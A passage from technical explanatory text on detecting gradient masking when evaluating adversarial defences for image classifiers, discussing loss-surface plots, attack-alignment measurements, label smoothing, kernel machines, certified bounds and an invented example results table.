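for a range of values of a and b. Evaluators often use the gradient's direction for u and a random direction for v. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 independent directions, so the plot leaves out nearly all of the surface.

A plot of the loss along two directions can miss ruggedness in a third. The loss x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) looks like a tilted plane when plotted along x₁ and x₃, and the ripples appear only if x₂ is one of the directions. Even then, a plot with eleven evenly spaced points along x₂ from −8/255 to 8/255 would look smooth, because the points lie almost exactly one ripple apart. A smooth plot is therefore only weak evidence against ruggedness, while a bumpy plot is good evidence for it, provided that the bumps don't come from randomness in the model.

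Averaging over many images makes a plot more representative. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* plots the average loss along the gradient's direction. The loss rises quickly and stays high for undefended networks, and rises much less for defended networks that don't mask their gradients. For networks that do mask their gradients, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then drops, so a full-size step goes past the peak.

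### Measuring linearity and alignment

The same paper tries to replace such plots with single numbers. It measures five properties of 25 CIFAR-10 networks: the six that it classes as masked, 16 other defended networks and three undefended ones. These are the ranges, with the first and third measurements taken at 8/255:

| Measurement | Masked | Defended, not masked | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
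| Cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| Cosine between perturbations at successive PGD steps | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Relative error of the first-order expansion | 2.0–11.3 | 0.09–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.02–0.74 | 0.008–0.05 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Cosine between score gradients at the image and at DeepFool's boundary point | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

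The first three measurements completely separate the masked networks from the other defended ones, but the last two do not. The paper suggests that DeepFool's own errors may distort the DeepFool measurement.

Some of the agreement between low cosines and masking is built in, because the paper identified masked networks partly by the gap between their accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. A low cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations is closely related to that gap. Undefended networks also have cosines as low as those of masked ones. A low cosine therefore shows that the gradient is unreliable over the perturbation budget, which is a reason to distrust a *high* accuracy under PGD. Only Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter combined masking with high accuracy under PGD. Their cosines were 0.45 and 0.48, compared with at least 0.65 for the other published defences.

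Comparing FGSM with PGD can also miss the worst kind of ruggedness. Suppose the loss is the average of x + 0.05 sin(100x) over thousands of inputs scattered across the ripples, and PGD starts at the image and takes tiny steps. PGD moves each input a short way in the gradient's direction and gets stuck, while FGSM moves it much farther in the same direction. The cosine between the two perturbations is about 0.86, higher than for any network in the table, although both attacks are very weak. Gradient alignment would be only about 0.07. It detects this ruggedness because it uses random points within the budget rather than the point where PGD ends up.

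### Masking without a rugged surface

Label smoothing can mask gradients without making the surface rugged. This common training technique subtracts a smoothing factor α from the correct class's target probability of 1 and divides it equally among all K classes, including the correct one. The target is then 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, which gives targets of 0.19 and 0.09. They used no adversarial training, yet the network looked far more robust than adversarially trained ones under ordinary PGD:

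| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.74% |
| FGSM | 67.17% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% |
| PGD, 40 steps of ε/20 | 73.15% |
| APGD-CE | 6.86% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.15% |

Two of the warning signs appear here. FGSM was a more effective attack than 20-step PGD, and examples transferred from an ordinary network were far more effective than either. But 10-step PGD beat FGSM, so an evaluator who ran PGD with only 10 steps would have missed the first sign.

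The loss function may explain this. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit's lead grows. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest at a fixed lead of ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, so training pulls the lead toward this value from both sides. This could make the loss flat around each image, where the gradient gives little information about the steeper slopes farther away. Fu and colleagues found that attacks worked better with larger steps or a starting point farther from the original image. An ℓ2 attack reduced accuracy to 37.8% when it started at the original image and to 8.5% when it started at a black one.

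*Guidance Through Surrogate* also argues that label smoothing makes the loss smooth near the training images but not farther out. But this argument is about the gradient used in training, and an attacker can use the ordinary loss instead. Fu and colleagues say they did not find out why label smoothing has this effect. The evidence for a smooth surface is therefore indirect, but a rugged surface is not needed to explain these results.

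How much label smoothing masks gradients also depends on the rest of the training. When *Guidance Through Surrogate* combined label smoothing with single-step training from a large random start, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to about 75%. Training with ten attack steps instead of one removed most of the masking.

### Masking in a kernel machine

Yadav and colleagues found a case that looks much more like ruggedness. A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to each training example. A random feature classifier approximates this score by summing many waves with random frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel, the frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few waves are extremely fast. A wave that is 1,000 times faster than another of the same height contributes 1,000 times as much to the gradient but no more to the score. A few fast waves can therefore determine the gradient's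 direction.

On KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, a Laplacian classifier with 50,000 random features had 89.43% accuracy without an attack. At 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 84.62% and SPSA reduced it to 30.12%. Yadav and colleagues saw masking in Laplacian random feature classifiers with both training losses they used, and attribute it to the heavy-tailed frequencies. PGD was the stronger attack on a similar classifier based on the Gaussian kernel, reducing accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) to 42.91%, compared with 49.19% for SPSA.

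They report no masking in their other kernel machines, including those that use the Laplacian kernel without random features. Their only evidence is that SPSA did worse than PGD on these models. But SPSA used just 16 or 32 samples per step, and one Laplacian model at 40/255 kept 61.42% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 13.52% under PGD. An attack this weak could easily fail to reveal moderate masking.

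A Gaussian kernel model kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a perturbation size of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. This comparison is in some doubt because both white-box attacks behind it maximise cross-entropy. A margin loss and the gradient-free Square attack would be worth trying before accepting it.

### Smoothness does not measure robustness

Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images for each of three small networks. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1).

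| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained at 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The loss followed similar paths on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at an average of 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. This comparison does not support Durgule's conclusion that loss paths do not reliably distinguish models of different robustness, because the paths come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust. The large difference in their accuracy is at 0.2.

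The gradient measurements are better evidence. The average cosine between successive gradients at the first step was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the abstract describes gradient alignment as similar for the two. The network with less stable gradients was more robust at the larger budget, which is the opposite of what we would see if smoothness measured robustness.

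A cosine of 0.198 may also mean that PGD was a poor attack on that network and that some of its 68.2% accuracy comes from masking. Durgule used only PGD and names AutoAttack as a possible next step. Durgule's preferred measurement, the number of steps before the model first makes a mistake, also relies on PGD, so it can't settle whether masking contributed to the accuracy.

### What certified bounds can settle

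A certified bound can prove that a model is robust on a given image, which a failed attack cannot do. The bound guarantees that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer, however misleading the gradients are.

The simplest kind of robustness proof limits how fast the scores can change. If the correct class leads by 4 and this lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 2 can change the answer. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. If a proof covers 40% of images and the model still classifies 55% correctly under the strongest attack, robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. The remaining 15% of images are neither proven robust nor misclassified under the attack.

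Ruggedness weakens these proofs. Suppose that the lead at distance x is 1 − x − 0.01 sin(1000x). The lead first reaches zero at a distance of about 0.99, but its slope can be as steep as 11. Dividing the starting lead of 1 by that slope guarantees safety only up to 1/11, or about 0.09. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the model is vulnerable. Certification is also difficult in practice for neural networks and, as Yadav and colleagues note, for kernel machines. A proof holds only for the images, norm and budget used in it.

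### Reading a table of results

These invented results are for a defence with no random parts, tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The budget is 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88% |
| FGSM | 63% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 58% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 57% |
| PGD, 200 steps, margin loss | 56% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 16/255 | 51% |
| PGD, no limit | 0% |
| 100,000 random points per image | 87% |
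| Square | 60% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.06 |

None of the five warning signs is clearly present. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM, Square and random search do, reduces it to 0% when the budget is unlimited, and is more effective with a larger budget. But doubling the budget lowers accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 26 to 34 points for the unmasked defences in the 2022 study.

The next step is to check the results for individual images. Suppose that Square fools 80 of the 570 images that survived 200 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy is then at most 49%, and PGD has missed adversarial examples.

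The table also helps explain why. Taking ten times as many steps or using a different loss changed little, so neither the step count nor the choice of loss is likely to be the main problem. A gradient alignment of 0.06 means gradients at different points within the budget are almost perpendicular to each other. Rounding errors could cause that, so the evaluator should recompute the gradients with higher precision. If the alignment stays at 0.06, roughness is the most likely cause.

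The best attack to run next is therefore PGD with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, at several noise levels. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should also run ordinary PGD with the same total number of gradients. If averaging lowers accuracy to 20% and the extra gradients alone do not, most of the apparent robustness was due to masking. If accuracy stays near 49%, that figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The next step is then to design an attack for this specific defence, perhaps by transferring examples from a copy of the model trained without the defence's unusual component.
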